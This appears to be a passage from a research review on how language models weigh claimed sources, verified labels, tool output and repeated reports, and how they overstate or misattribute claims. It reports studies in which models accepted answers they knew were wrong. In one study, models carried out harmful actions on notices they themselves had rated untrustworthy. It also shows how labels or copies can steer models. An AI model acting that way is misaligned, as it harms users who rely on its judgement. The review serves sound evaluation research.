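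In all five open-weight models, a hedged note ("One source suggests the answer might be X") changed the fewest answers, and a note citing a "verified source" changed the most. Gemma-4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time after a hedged note, 21% after "It is strongly suggested", and 66% or more when the note mentioned a verified source. The notes differ in how certain they sound as well as in the source they name, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word "verified".

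A model that reasons well can still have a high flip rate. Gemma-4 was right on 90% of the questions without a note, so its odds of being right on a typical one were 9 to 1. Suppose a verified source is right 95% of the time. Its answer has a likelihood ratio of 19, so when the source disagrees with Gemma-4, the source has a 68% chance of being correct, and Gemma-4 should switch. OLMo-3.1 did no better than guessing on these questions, so it had even more reason to follow the source.

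But the models also changed correct answers about facts they should have been almost sure of. Qwen3.5 changed the third colour of the Hungarian flag from green to blue, and OLMo-3.1 changed the number of human ribs from 24 to 22. If a model's odds of being right about the flag were 1,000 to 1, the same source would reduce them only to about 53 to 1. Nothing in the notes showed who had verified the answer or how, so 95% was also a generous assumption.

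The endorsement had less effect when it appeared in a block marked as a retrieved document. In the four open models tested this way, the wrong-answer rate was 41–70%, compared with 83–98% when the endorsement came as a note. The models still deferred often, but the headline flip rates probably overstate the effect of a search system returning a page marked "verified".

These experiments also measure a narrow effect. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a similar audit, counts only cases in which a bare, unverified attribution moves a model from the right option to the wrong option named in the prompt. A model reading the crane report would have pages of evidence to weigh and more chances to misread it.

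### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

The models Kumar and Chopra tested varied widely in how much more they deferred to a source than to a user who claimed to be an expert. Grok-4.20's rate of wrong answers rose by 80 percentage points when a verified source endorsed them and by 1 point when the user did. GPT-5.4's rate rose by 35 points with the source's endorsement and fell by 3 with the user's. The difference was smaller in other models. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and in Qwen3.5 the user's endorsement had 85% of the effect of the source's.

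The researchers then recorded the open models' internal activity with and without each kind of endorsement, and took the average difference as the pattern for that endorsement. This let them remove a pattern while a model was answering and see which kind of deference decreased.

| Model | Pattern removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
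| Qwen3.5 | Source | −70 points | −17 points |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −11 | −42 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −78 | +8 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9 | −16 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64 | −37 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0 | −34 |

The separation was clear in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS but only partial in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source pattern reduced agreement with users about as much as removing the user pattern did. The two patterns are also very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. Kumar and Chopra suggest that most of each pattern encodes the fact that somebody endorsed an answer, and a small part encodes who endorsed it.

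A separate intervention supports this. Without changing the prompt, the researchers shifted the model's activity from that produced by a source's endorsement towards that produced by a user's endorsement. This closed 55–61% of the gap between the two in all three models. But the method has limits. In OLMo-2, removing the pattern for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources just as much. In Gemma-4, none of the patterns gave reliable control, although the model deferred to sources as readily as most of the others.

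### Does a more expert source have more influence?

*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models on multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. Each question appeared once on its own and eight times with an added line in which one of four people endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one. For medicine, the four ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

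DeepSeek-R1 gave the clearest results. On its own, it answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly. Accuracy fell by 2 percentage points when a student endorsed a wrong answer and by 36 when a physician did. It rose by 38 points when the physician endorsed the right answer but fell by 13 when the student did, as if a student's support counted against an answer.

The physician's endorsement also made the model more confident, which Mammen and colleagues measured by how far the model concentrated its probability on one option. They emphasize that confidence rose even when the physician was wrong, but it rose more than twice as much when the physician was right, so the model retained some ability to tell good endorsements from bad ones.

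Whether this deference is harmful depends on how often the physician is right. With a correct endorsement the model scored 92.4%, and with a wrong one 18.7%. If physicians were right in a share *r* of cases, its accuracy would be:

92.4*r* + 18.7(1 − *r*)

This exceeds 54.3% whenever *r* is above about 48%. A real physician should easily score above 48% on medical exam questions, so DeepSeek-R1 would benefit from using the physician's answers, though it would benefit more if it could detect the physician's errors.

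*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* derives the same break-even point as a general formula and applies it to nine models doing arithmetic. The researchers considered a source that was right 80% of the time and otherwise wrong by a small amount. Always consulting this source gave accuracy at most 9.5 points lower than consulting it only when it would help, while never consulting it gave accuracy 18 to 35 points lower. The break-even point rises with the model's own competence, so the same source can improve a model's accuracy on hard problems and reduce it on easy ones.

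Mammen and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason step by step are just as susceptible, but their method can't really show this because they read the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the models write out any reasoning. Some scores were therefore close to chance, and in a few models even wrong endorsements raised accuracy. No model they tested had more than 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

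One-line endorsements also poorly imitate legal or medical documents. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tested models with fuller reference material, including on questions about EU law in which a citation's validity depends on its date, jurisdiction and rank among other laws. Reliable material corrected some wrong legal answers, while misleading citations led models away from right ones. Larger models were more prone to rationalize a false authority. In medicine, verified material left good models about as accurate as before or slightly more accurate. Official-looking text can therefore both correct and mislead the same models, and a test that supplies only false citations would miss the corrections.

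### Which sources models prefer

If two sources disagree and the model knows nothing about the subject, its choice shows how it ranks them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, created 7,440 such conflicts about fictional people, buildings, events and other things, each with two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. They asked 13 open models which detail was correct, first without naming any sources and then with an invented source for each table.

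The researchers measured preference as the change in an answer's probability when sources are added. Suppose a model gives one birth date a 50% chance when neither table has a source. If the chance rises to 65% when that date is attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user, the model's preference for the registry is 15 percentage points. The researchers showed every pair of tables in both orders, since many models favour an option because of its position.

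Across the models, government agencies ranked first, newspapers second, and named individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model preferred a table with any source, even an account with a name like @GrantedMortal7505, to a table marked "No source available".

Preferring the registry is sensible because its purpose is to record births. Schuster and colleagues say they are describing the models' preferences, not recommending them, since no ranking of sources is right in every context. A physicist may be a better source on atomic submarines than a newspaper, and a powerful group may have taken control of the institution that publishes the official account.

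Most models seldom declined to answer. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less, even when no sources were named and they had no basis for choosing. Only one model, a mid-sized version of Qwen2.5, gave it more than 50%. Naming the sources usually changed these figures little. Four larger models were far more willing to abstain than the rest.

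Repetition could overturn the ranking. When the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, under the same username, all 13 models favoured it over the government's. A second copy from the same source should have changed nothing. When two different users shared the heading of a single table, by contrast, the models kept their preference for the government, although two users who agree might be real corroboration. The models were responding to repeated text more than to the number of sources. (The researchers partly corrected this in one small model by retraining it.)

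Other evidence suggests that how much models trust a source depends on the subject. Khan, Amani and colleagues showed 12 models pairs of news stories, research papers and products that had equivalent content but different sources (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026). They report that models chose a paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time when the topic was health, but only 19% when it was computer vision. A reader should likewise give a port authority more weight on its own cranes than on a crane driver's health.

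Khan and colleagues call these preferences largely rational but found odd exceptions. Some models preferred news outlets with fewer followers. Models also often treated an outlet's age differently when the prompt gave a founding date instead of a number of years, although the two express the same fact.

### Who can write the label

All these experiments tested claimed provenance, meaning that the researchers simply typed the source's name or credentials into the prompt. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* also measured the effect of role-based provenance, which is a message's position in the conversation.

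In one experiment, models received arithmetic problems along with a proposed answer. For example, a calculator might report 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. All nine models accepted wrong answers more often when they appeared in the slot for a tool's output than when a user stated them. The name of the tool made little difference. The wording of the user's own message had a similar effect, even though a user can claim a calculator result without having used a calculator. Every model accepted a wrong number more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points.

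Some extra trust in a calculator is reasonable, since calculators are more accurate at arithmetic than people. The researchers therefore compared the models with a reader who follows Bayes' rule. They found that the models' updates roughly fit this formula:

new odds = (old odds)^*w* × effect of the source

For a Bayesian reader, *w* is 1, and the formula is the ordinary odds rule. In the nine models, *w* was between 0.20 and 0.65, so they discounted what they already knew before adding the source's contribution. With a *w* of 0.5, a model that favours the right answer by 9 to 1 starts from 3 to 1. In every model, the discount was steeper for tool output than for a user's statement. One small version of Gemma had a *w* of zero for tool output, so it ignored its initial preference between the two answers. This discounting is better evidence of excessive deference than a flip rate, because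 even a very accurate source gives no reason to discount prior knowledge.

Models also accepted answers that they could tell were wrong. On logic puzzles, they adopted 93–100% of the proposed solutions that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 196 false notices about payments, passwords and schedules. Five models rated how credible each notice was and then received a user's request to act on it. Depending on the model, they carried out the harmful action for 27–99% of the notices they had rated untrustworthy. Some of this was probably obedience to the user, since the models took harmful actions less often when the researchers removed the direct request.

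A model's stated doubts and preferences are poor guides to what it will do. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated a proposed answer slightly higher when the prompt attributed it to them rather than to another source. Yet when given the chance to correct wrong answers, they corrected every one under both labels, in more than 2,000 replies. The labels may have done so little damage because they named an author without calling the answer verified.

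None of these experiments tested authenticated provenance. Proving that a message came from a calculator would not stop a model from giving real calculator output too much weight.

### An official record with gaps

In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) gave models an official-looking record together with documents that contradicted it. They used RFCs, the numbered documents that set technical standards for the internet. The publisher of the RFCs keeps an index of which ones have been replaced. Four models acted as judges and checked whether an answer relied on an outdated RFC.

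The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both the old RFC and its replacement, but the researchers removed sentences that announced the replacement. The judges therefore had to infer that the old RFC had been replaced, for instance from a newer document with almost the same title and abstract. In some runs they also received a line from an "amendment record lookup". The researchers had deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed 24 outdated RFCs as "in force".

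The table shows how many outdated citations each judge caught among these 24. Every row compares a model with itself on the same items.

| Judge | Texts alone | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labelled an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
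| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

With the incomplete record, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed without comment 22 outdated citations that it had caught from the texts alone. In one case, the newer document was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic". When Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half of the replacements, every judge again caught fewer outdated citations than before and caught none that it had missed before.

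This experiment is the closest of these to the authenticity-as-proof error, especially in the version where the line read "no replacement recorded". The line was true, and the judges would have been right to conclude that the record listed no replacement. But they also accepted that there had been none, despite the evidence in front of them. A model would make the same mistake if it read "no defect recorded" in a crane's register and concluded that the crane was sound, despite an engineer's photograph of a cracked weld.

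The resemblance has limits. The judges had to decide whether one document had replaced another, which can be settled by checking the publisher's full index. They were not asked what caused an event or who was at fault. The trivia, exam and arithmetic questions in the other studies were not about cause or fault either, so their error rates cannot be taken as the rate at which a model would infer fault from a genuine accident report.

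Trusting the record was also defensible. A reader who believes that a record lists 95% of replacements should divide the odds of a replacement by 20 when the record shows none, but a reader who knows that it omits half should only halve them. The judges had no information about completeness unless the researchers added the warning. When the record was correct, the judges caught at least 47 of the 48 outdated citations by following it, although a simple lookup program would have caught all of them.

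Shah and colleagues consider two other explanations. The record's line was short and came just before the task, so it may have stood out more than the abstracts, or the judges may have treated it as part of the question instead of evidence to weigh. The results with the unverified label and the warning favour reliance on the record over these explanations, at least for the three larger judges. The line was just as short and prominent in those versions, but the judges recovered most of the lost catches. Claude's recovery was too small to be statistically significant.

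The reply format hid some of the conflicts the judges had detected between the record and the texts. When the researchers let them report such conflicts, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, while the other three judges rarely or never did.

The test also included 48 matched controls, in which a newer RFC had updated an older one without replacing it, so citing the older one was still correct. Given only the texts, GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of these citations outdated and Gemini six. Neither made this mistake when shown the record's "in force" line, which was accurate for these RFCs. When the warning was added, GPT-5.5 again made eight mistakes and Gemini six. The warning seems to have led both models to disregard the record, even where it was right.

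## How models claim more than their documents support

In many of the experiments on official labels, the model followed a source that was wrong, but a model can also mislead its user by claiming more than a correct source supports. Suppose the port authority writes in the crane report that its engineers found no record of an inspection before the collapse, and that a rival firm's manager thinks the contractor never inspects anything. Ten news sites reprint this. A model that reads all eleven pages might answer that a missed inspection caused the collapse, that the contractor never inspects its cranes, and that eleven sources agree. Every page is genuine, and a user who follows the links will find text about the right crane. But the model has inferred a cause from a missing record, presented the manager's opinion as a fact, and counted one report eleven times.

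Researchers have mostly studied these mistakes separately, using invented or specially selected examples. The error rates they report are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often users encounter these mistakes.

### Strengthening the claim

*Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) introduces ForceBench, a benchmark that tests whether models notice when a claim is stronger than its source. Each item has one real passage and two nearly identical claims. The passage supports one claim, while the other goes further than the passage does in one of five ways, which the researchers call axes.

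| Axis | Claim the passage supports | Claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | Taking sodium valproate in pregnancy is associated with a risk of up to 40% of neurodevelopmental disorders in the child | Taking it results in that risk |
| Modality (certainty) | Some evidence suggests men may have been more susceptible to the plague of 1361–1362 | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | In a trial, one drug was not superior to another for a type of severe seizure in children | It was not superior for patients with such seizures |
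| Time | As of 2019, New Jersey had nine casinos | There are currently nine |
| Number | Each Ebola patient typically infects around 1.5 to 2.0 others | Each patient infects 2.0 others |

Valproate may well cause these disorders, but a passage that reports only an association does not show this. Wang and colleagues therefore told their annotators to ignore outside knowledge and judge only the passage's warrant, meaning what a reader can justifiably claim from it, and how strongly and broadly.

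The relation axis matters most for the crane report. It covers claims that treat an association as a cause, or a mention as proof, as when a reader learns that an inspection was missed and concludes that this caused the collapse.

Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs, and the main test used 198 of those that passed. Four models (Qwen 3.6 Flash, GLM 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) then judged each claim separately, using a generic prompt to decide whether the accompanying passage supported it. "Fully supported" scored 1, "partially supported" scored 0.5, and every other answer scored 0. The researchers counted a violation whenever the stronger claim scored at least as high as the supported one.

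The judges had violations in 374 of 792 comparisons (47.2%). Ties count as violations, so a judge that called both claims "fully supported" failed that pair. This rule is reasonable because equal scores don't help a writer choose between the claims, but it makes the judges hard to compare with other methods. A simple program that counted the words shared by claim and passage had a violation rate of only 32.8%, probably in part because its finer scores rarely tied.

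The judges did best on the relation axis. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single word often shows the change from association to cause, whereas dates, ranges and hedges are easier to miss. But an accident report may contain no such word. If one paragraph describes the missed inspection and the next describes the collapse, a model can infer on its own that one caused the other.

ForceBench cannot show how common overstatement is, because the researchers chose passages with clear limits that a claim could exceed. It also tests models as judges of other people's sentences. It deliberately leaves out the source's authority, so it does not show whether an official letterhead makes the problem worse. The wording of the question caused part of the failure, since asking explicitly about the strength of the claim cut the failure rate to 24.5%.

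### Real quotations with partial support

Models that write their own answers have a different pattern of errors. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 invented clinical questions and sections from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The models had to attach a short word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked that each quotation appeared in the guideline, and another model judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim. That model's verdicts closely matched those of two human annotators.

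Claude Opus 5 attached a real quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The highest rates of full support were 78.3% for GPT-5-mini and 75.6% for GPT-5.4. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the advice about aspirin and the dose but did not mention the twelfth week, so checking only that the quotation was real would not have shown that the timing was unsupported.

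Most of these gaps were much less serious than turning an association into a cause. Across the 14 models, 7,049 claims had at least one real quotation, and in 3,145 of them the quotations gave only partial support or none. The researchers sorted these 3,145 claims by the main problem:

| Problem | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a detail that the quotation lacks | 2,725 | 87% |
| Strengthened a recommendation, such as "should" into "must" | 293 | 9% |
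| Widened the group of patients | 115 | 4% |
| Turned an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

The added details were usually in the guidelines. When the judging model searched the sections that Opus 5 had read, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So Opus 5 had mostly read the evidence but quoted too little of it. This omission wastes the time of a doctor who wants to check the answer, but it is a smaller fault than inventing the advice.

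These results suggest that current models seldom present an association as a cause when they answer from clinical guidelines and have to quote them. Opus 5 did so in five of 645 quoted claims, and no other model did so more than twice. But guidelines mostly recommend treatments, so the questions may have given the models few chances to make this mistake. An accident report would be a harder test, because the user wants to know the cause and the evidence may be incomplete. Making recommendations sound stronger than they are is still a problem, occurring in about 6% of quoted claims for Opus 5 and 3% for GPT-5.4.

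### Losing the speaker

A genuine transcript of a Senate hearing proves that a senator gave an opinion, but a model summarizing it can leave out the senator and state the opinion as fact. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports this error in a test of three AI tools on a common task for journalists, finding answers in a large collection of documents.

The study used 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. In July and August 2025, the researchers loaded samples of 10 or 100 documents into ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM, and all 300 into Gemini and NotebookLM. They asked five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to one about specific testimony and data from particular court cases. One researcher checked the answers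 sentence by sentence.

Overall, 30% of the answers contained at least one hallucination, defined as a statement that the documents did not support. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and for Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they made unsupported remarks about a document, such as that its author had written it for a general audience, or they left out whose view they were reporting. They presented a senator's opinion as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers, and they repeated worries from a news article without attributing them to the source it had cited. Sometimes a tool hedged with a phrase like "is seen as", which still didn't tell the reader who saw it that way.

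Hagar and colleagues did not separately count cases where a tool dropped the speaker, so their percentages cover unsupported statements of every kind. The percentages are also rough because they come from one annotator, one subject and a few dozen answers. NotebookLM's lower rate may be due to its linking statements to passages in the documents, but it also differs from the other tools in more ways than this.

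A model does not have to name a source for every claim. If the port authority reports that the crane stood on a particular quay, and nobody disputes it, the model can state it as fact. Repeating "according to the authority" would make the answer hard to read and suggest doubt where there is none. The model should name the source when others dispute the claim or when the source has something to gain. For example, if a rival says the contractor "never inspects anything", the reader needs to know that the claim came from a rival.

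### Marking who is committed to a claim

A model has to recognize who is making a claim before it can attribute the claim correctly. Linguists test this with FactBank, a collection of news text in which annotators have marked how far each source presents each event as real. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) gives the example "Trurit Inc. said it is phasing out legacy routers." The writer of this sentence is committed to the company having said this, but takes no position on whether it is phasing out the routers. Only the company is committed to that.

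The same analysis applies to "The port authority reported that the contractor skipped the inspection." The writer claims that the authority reported this, and the authority claims that it happened. A reader who concludes that the writer has confirmed the skipped inspection has mistaken the authority's claim for the writer's.

Murzaku and Rambow tested seven models on this task without training them for it. For each sentence, a model had to list the events, the sources and each source's commitment. The researchers scored the lists with F1, which is 100% only if a model finds every correct entry and adds no wrong ones. The best score for the author's commitments was 78.9%, from OpenAI's o1. For the commitments of people and organizations the author mentions, the best score was 25.3%, from DeepSeek R1.

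The low score exaggerates how badly the models understood the sentences. An entry counted only if the source, event and commitment all matched, and FactBank has unusual naming conventions, such as recording "Trurit Inc." as just "Inc." The researchers tried to correct for these conventions by having GPT-4o convert the names. Of the R1 mistakes they analyzed, 123 involved the wrong source, often because the model named the author instead of the person quoted. Another 150 were missing or extra events, which have little to do with tracking speakers. In the remaining 53, the model chose the wrong degree of commitment. For example, it might treat Mary as having bought an apple when she had only offered to buy one.

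These models are now old, and newer FactBank scores are hard to find. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, ran a different experiment on recent models, measuring how much they discount a statement when it comes from somebody else. Each model read a short description of a scene, estimated the probability of a further statement about it, and then estimated it again after receiving one more piece of information. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely. Jhang introduced the same information either with "Here is something else you learned" or with "Someone said that".

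Information presented as something learned moved the estimates in the expected direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points, depending on the model. With "Someone said that", the shift was 2 to 9 points smaller in 13 of 15 model set-ups, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These models therefore distinguish a report from a fact. The test material has no correct probabilities, so it is unknown whether they discount the report by the right amount. The right discount would be smaller for a competent port authority than for an anonymous "someone".

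The experiment measures how models read a report, and a model that reads it correctly may still omit the speaker from a summary. Neither Jhang nor Hagar and colleagues show which current models no longer make this mistake.

Automated checkers can make a related mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that checked the output of cooperating models for contradictions. When one model reported another's false claim, the judge counted the report as a hallucination. A checker like this would penalize a model for writing "the manager said the contractor never inspects anything" if the contractor did inspect its cranes, even though the sentence accurately reports what the manager said.

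A claim may also pass through several speakers. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave twelve models prose accounts of chains in which a witness told one person, who told another, for up to six steps. The models had to say whether each person had seen the event, had heard about it from the witness, or had heard about it from someone who was not there. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes. GPT-4o-mini wrongly said that 44 of the 60 people furthest from the event had heard about it from the witness. When the researchers replaced the prose with a list of who told whom, it made the same mistake for 41. GPT-4o made no such mistakes with the prose but 29 with the list.

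### Counting copies as confirmation

The main part of LaunderBench tests what models do when several web pages repeat one weak claim. In one example, every page gives 1204 as the founding year of the invented town of Veramoor. Each page lists its sources, which all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus 4.8 traced it to the guess.

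Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 of these weak-origin scenarios, with five pages each, about invented subjects that no model could know from training. For 96 of them, they also wrote a matched control in which independent primary records supported the same claim. Without these controls, a model that doubted everything would get a perfect score. They asked each model to answer the question and state how well established the answer was. Another model then judged whether the answer presented the claim as established.

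| Model | Weak-origin claims presented as established | Controls presented as established |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% |
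| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% |

When the six models with the highest rates presented a weak claim as established, they cited agreement between several sources in 79% of the answers. Some models could recognize a weak origin when asked about it directly. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak origins, but presented 72 of the claims as established in its ordinary answers. Passing on a correct verdict about the origin prevented the mistake. When a page contained an editor's note that the claim was unverified, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established.

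The exact rates depend on which model wrote the scenarios. The five worst commercial models averaged 67% on the original scenarios, written by Opus 4.8, but 31% on a new set written by o3 and 39% on one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commercial models with high rates and those with near-zero rates remained in separate groups, but the two Qwen models improved greatly on at least one of the new sets. A rate such as GPT-4o's 72% therefore should not be taken as the chance that a real set of web pages will mislead it.

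A second experiment showed that two of the five models with rates near zero had not solved the problem. In the original scenarios, the forum post or blog at the end of the chain often sounded unreliable, so a model could reject the claim without following any citations. Jiao and colleagues therefore made 100 pairs of scenarios in which every page had the same neutral style, like an entry in a registry. Only two citations differed within each pair, so that the pages all depended on a single origin in one version and on two independent origins in the other.

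| Model | Presented as established, one shared origin (of 100) | Presented as established, two origins (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus 4.8 changed their answers substantially when the citations changed. Sonnet and Haiku presented most of the shared-origin claims as established, so their caution in the original test came from how the origin was written. When the researchers explicitly worded the origins as personal guesses, none of the twelve models presented more than 4% of claims as established, whether there was one origin or two.

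Sonnet or Haiku might rightly doubt a forum rumour copied by ten websites, but might treat ten copies of a well-written official report, such as the crane report, as support for one another.

Some of the careful models were probably too careful. Opus 4.8 accepted only half of the claims with two independent origins. Sonnet 4.6 rejected some of the original controls because their web addresses ended in ".example", a placeholder the researchers used for invented sites. When the researchers asked the question without the instruction to be accurate about the strength of the evidence, Sonnet 4.6 accepted 94 of the 96 controls and still accepted none of the weak-origin claims. At least part of its scepticism therefore came from that instruction.

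Jiao and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accepted none of the weak-origin claims and all 96 controls. In the neutral pairs, it accepted 18 claims with one origin and 99 with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus 4.8 have largely overcome this failure when the pages show their citations. Real pages often do not show them, and the researchers did not test that case, where a model would have to infer the copying from dates and similar wording.

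### Copied news

Copying without citation is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared the text of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and many copies would have fallen outside it. Of 150 sampled pairs, 123 were real copies, and the rest mostly shared standard text such as a login page. Of the real copies, 52 were news agency stories and 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner.

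The researchers then tested whether copies persuade models. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, showed four models reports from invented outlets, and asked them whether each claim was true. The table gives the share of claims each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reports in different words | Three reprints with a note that they are one source |
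|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no information about these people and accepted true and false claims about them at nearly the same rates. Accepting a false claim was therefore not a mistake in itself, but adding two more copies, with nothing else changed, should not have raised acceptance. Acceptance rose sharply in Llama and phi4, and the note had no significant effect on either. Llama seems to have responded to the number of outlets, because it accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet. However, both models accepted fewer claims after ten identical copies than after three.

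Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report from an unknown outlet, so adding copies could make little difference. Identical copies had no significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, even though anyone can ask a language model to rewrite an article.

With a note that the reports were one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim, true or false. It had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report with no note. Much of this drop, which looks like blanket scepticism, came from the lack of an "unsure" option. When Metales and colleagues allowed that answer, the model gave it for every claim with the note, and for 89% of claims after a single report. "Unsure" is a sensible answer about a stranger when the only evidence is one unverified report.

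In a simulation of a model that keeps learning from the news, the researchers spread each lie through one report and ten copies. A judge, either phi4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided which claims the model should learn. When the judge saw only the earliest report from each detected group of copies, phi4 accepted 33% of the lies instead of 57%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 65% instead of 75%. The share of true claims accepted fell by only about one percentage point for each judge.

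This works only if a program can find the copies. The text comparison caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 articles that three language models had reworded. Comparing the names, figures and quotations in two articles caught 81–91% of the rewrites, but only 17% of real article pairs that shared a source, because journalists who start from an agency story usually add names and figures of their own. Neither method can detect two sources that agree in advance to tell the same lie.

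Llama 3.2 and phi4 are small, and both Gemini models are from an older generation, so their results do not show that the strongest current models count reprints as confirmation.

### Evidence from real cases and products

Models make the same mistake with real claims as with invented subjects. Jiao and colleagues collected 20 documented incidents in which publications had repeated an unsupported claim, often from Wikipedia, such as the story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. After reading only pages that repeated the claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established, and Claude Opus 4.8 presented one. For ten of the incidents, the researchers added the old version of the Wikipedia article in which the claim had first appeared without a source. GPT-4o-mini still presented seven of the ten as established and counted the unsourced article as further support. Opus 4.8 presented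 none as established, but in at least three cases it had already recalled from training that the story was false, so its result does not show that it had traced the citations.

These tests used pages that the researchers had selected, and there is less evidence from chatbots as people actually use them. Hagar and colleagues tested subscription products, and the case in which a product presented a senator's opinion as fact is close to the authenticity-as-proof error. However, that opinion was about TikTok's dangers, not whether an event had taken place. In August 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online, but those failures involved forgeries and rumours, not genuine documents.

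Neither investigation provides a well-documented case in which a chatbot treated a genuine document as proof of an event. To document one, an investigator would need the document, the chatbot's full answer, and separate evidence of what happened. They would also need to know what else the chatbot had read, because it might have based its conclusion on a better source than the one it cited.

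## How to test a model for this error

Testing for this error requires showing that a model concludes an event happened because a document describing it is genuine. Existing benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, mostly measure instead whether a passage supports a claim, assuming the passage is true.

### What fact-checking benchmarks measure

In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) collected 185,445 short claims, which annotators wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. In a separate step, annotators looked for evidence in the introductions of Wikipedia articles and labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". The researchers told them to consider only the sentences they had selected and to ask, "do I have strong reason to believe the claim is true". For example, if the only evidence is a sentence describing Shakira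 as a Colombian singer, the claim that she is Canadian should be labelled "not enough info", because she could hold both citizenships.

This rule would catch some of the mistakes a reader could make with the crane report. If the port authority described a missed inspection and a collapse without connecting them, "not enough info" would be the right label for the claim that the missed inspection caused the collapse.

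*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses similar labels for 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organizations had examined. It adds a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", for claims on which sources disagree and for true claims that mislead by leaving out context. One annotator turned each fact-check into questions, answered them from the web and gave a verdict. Another annotator, who saw only the claim and these questions and answers, gave a second verdict. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. This procedure tests whether the recorded evidence is enough to reach the verdict.

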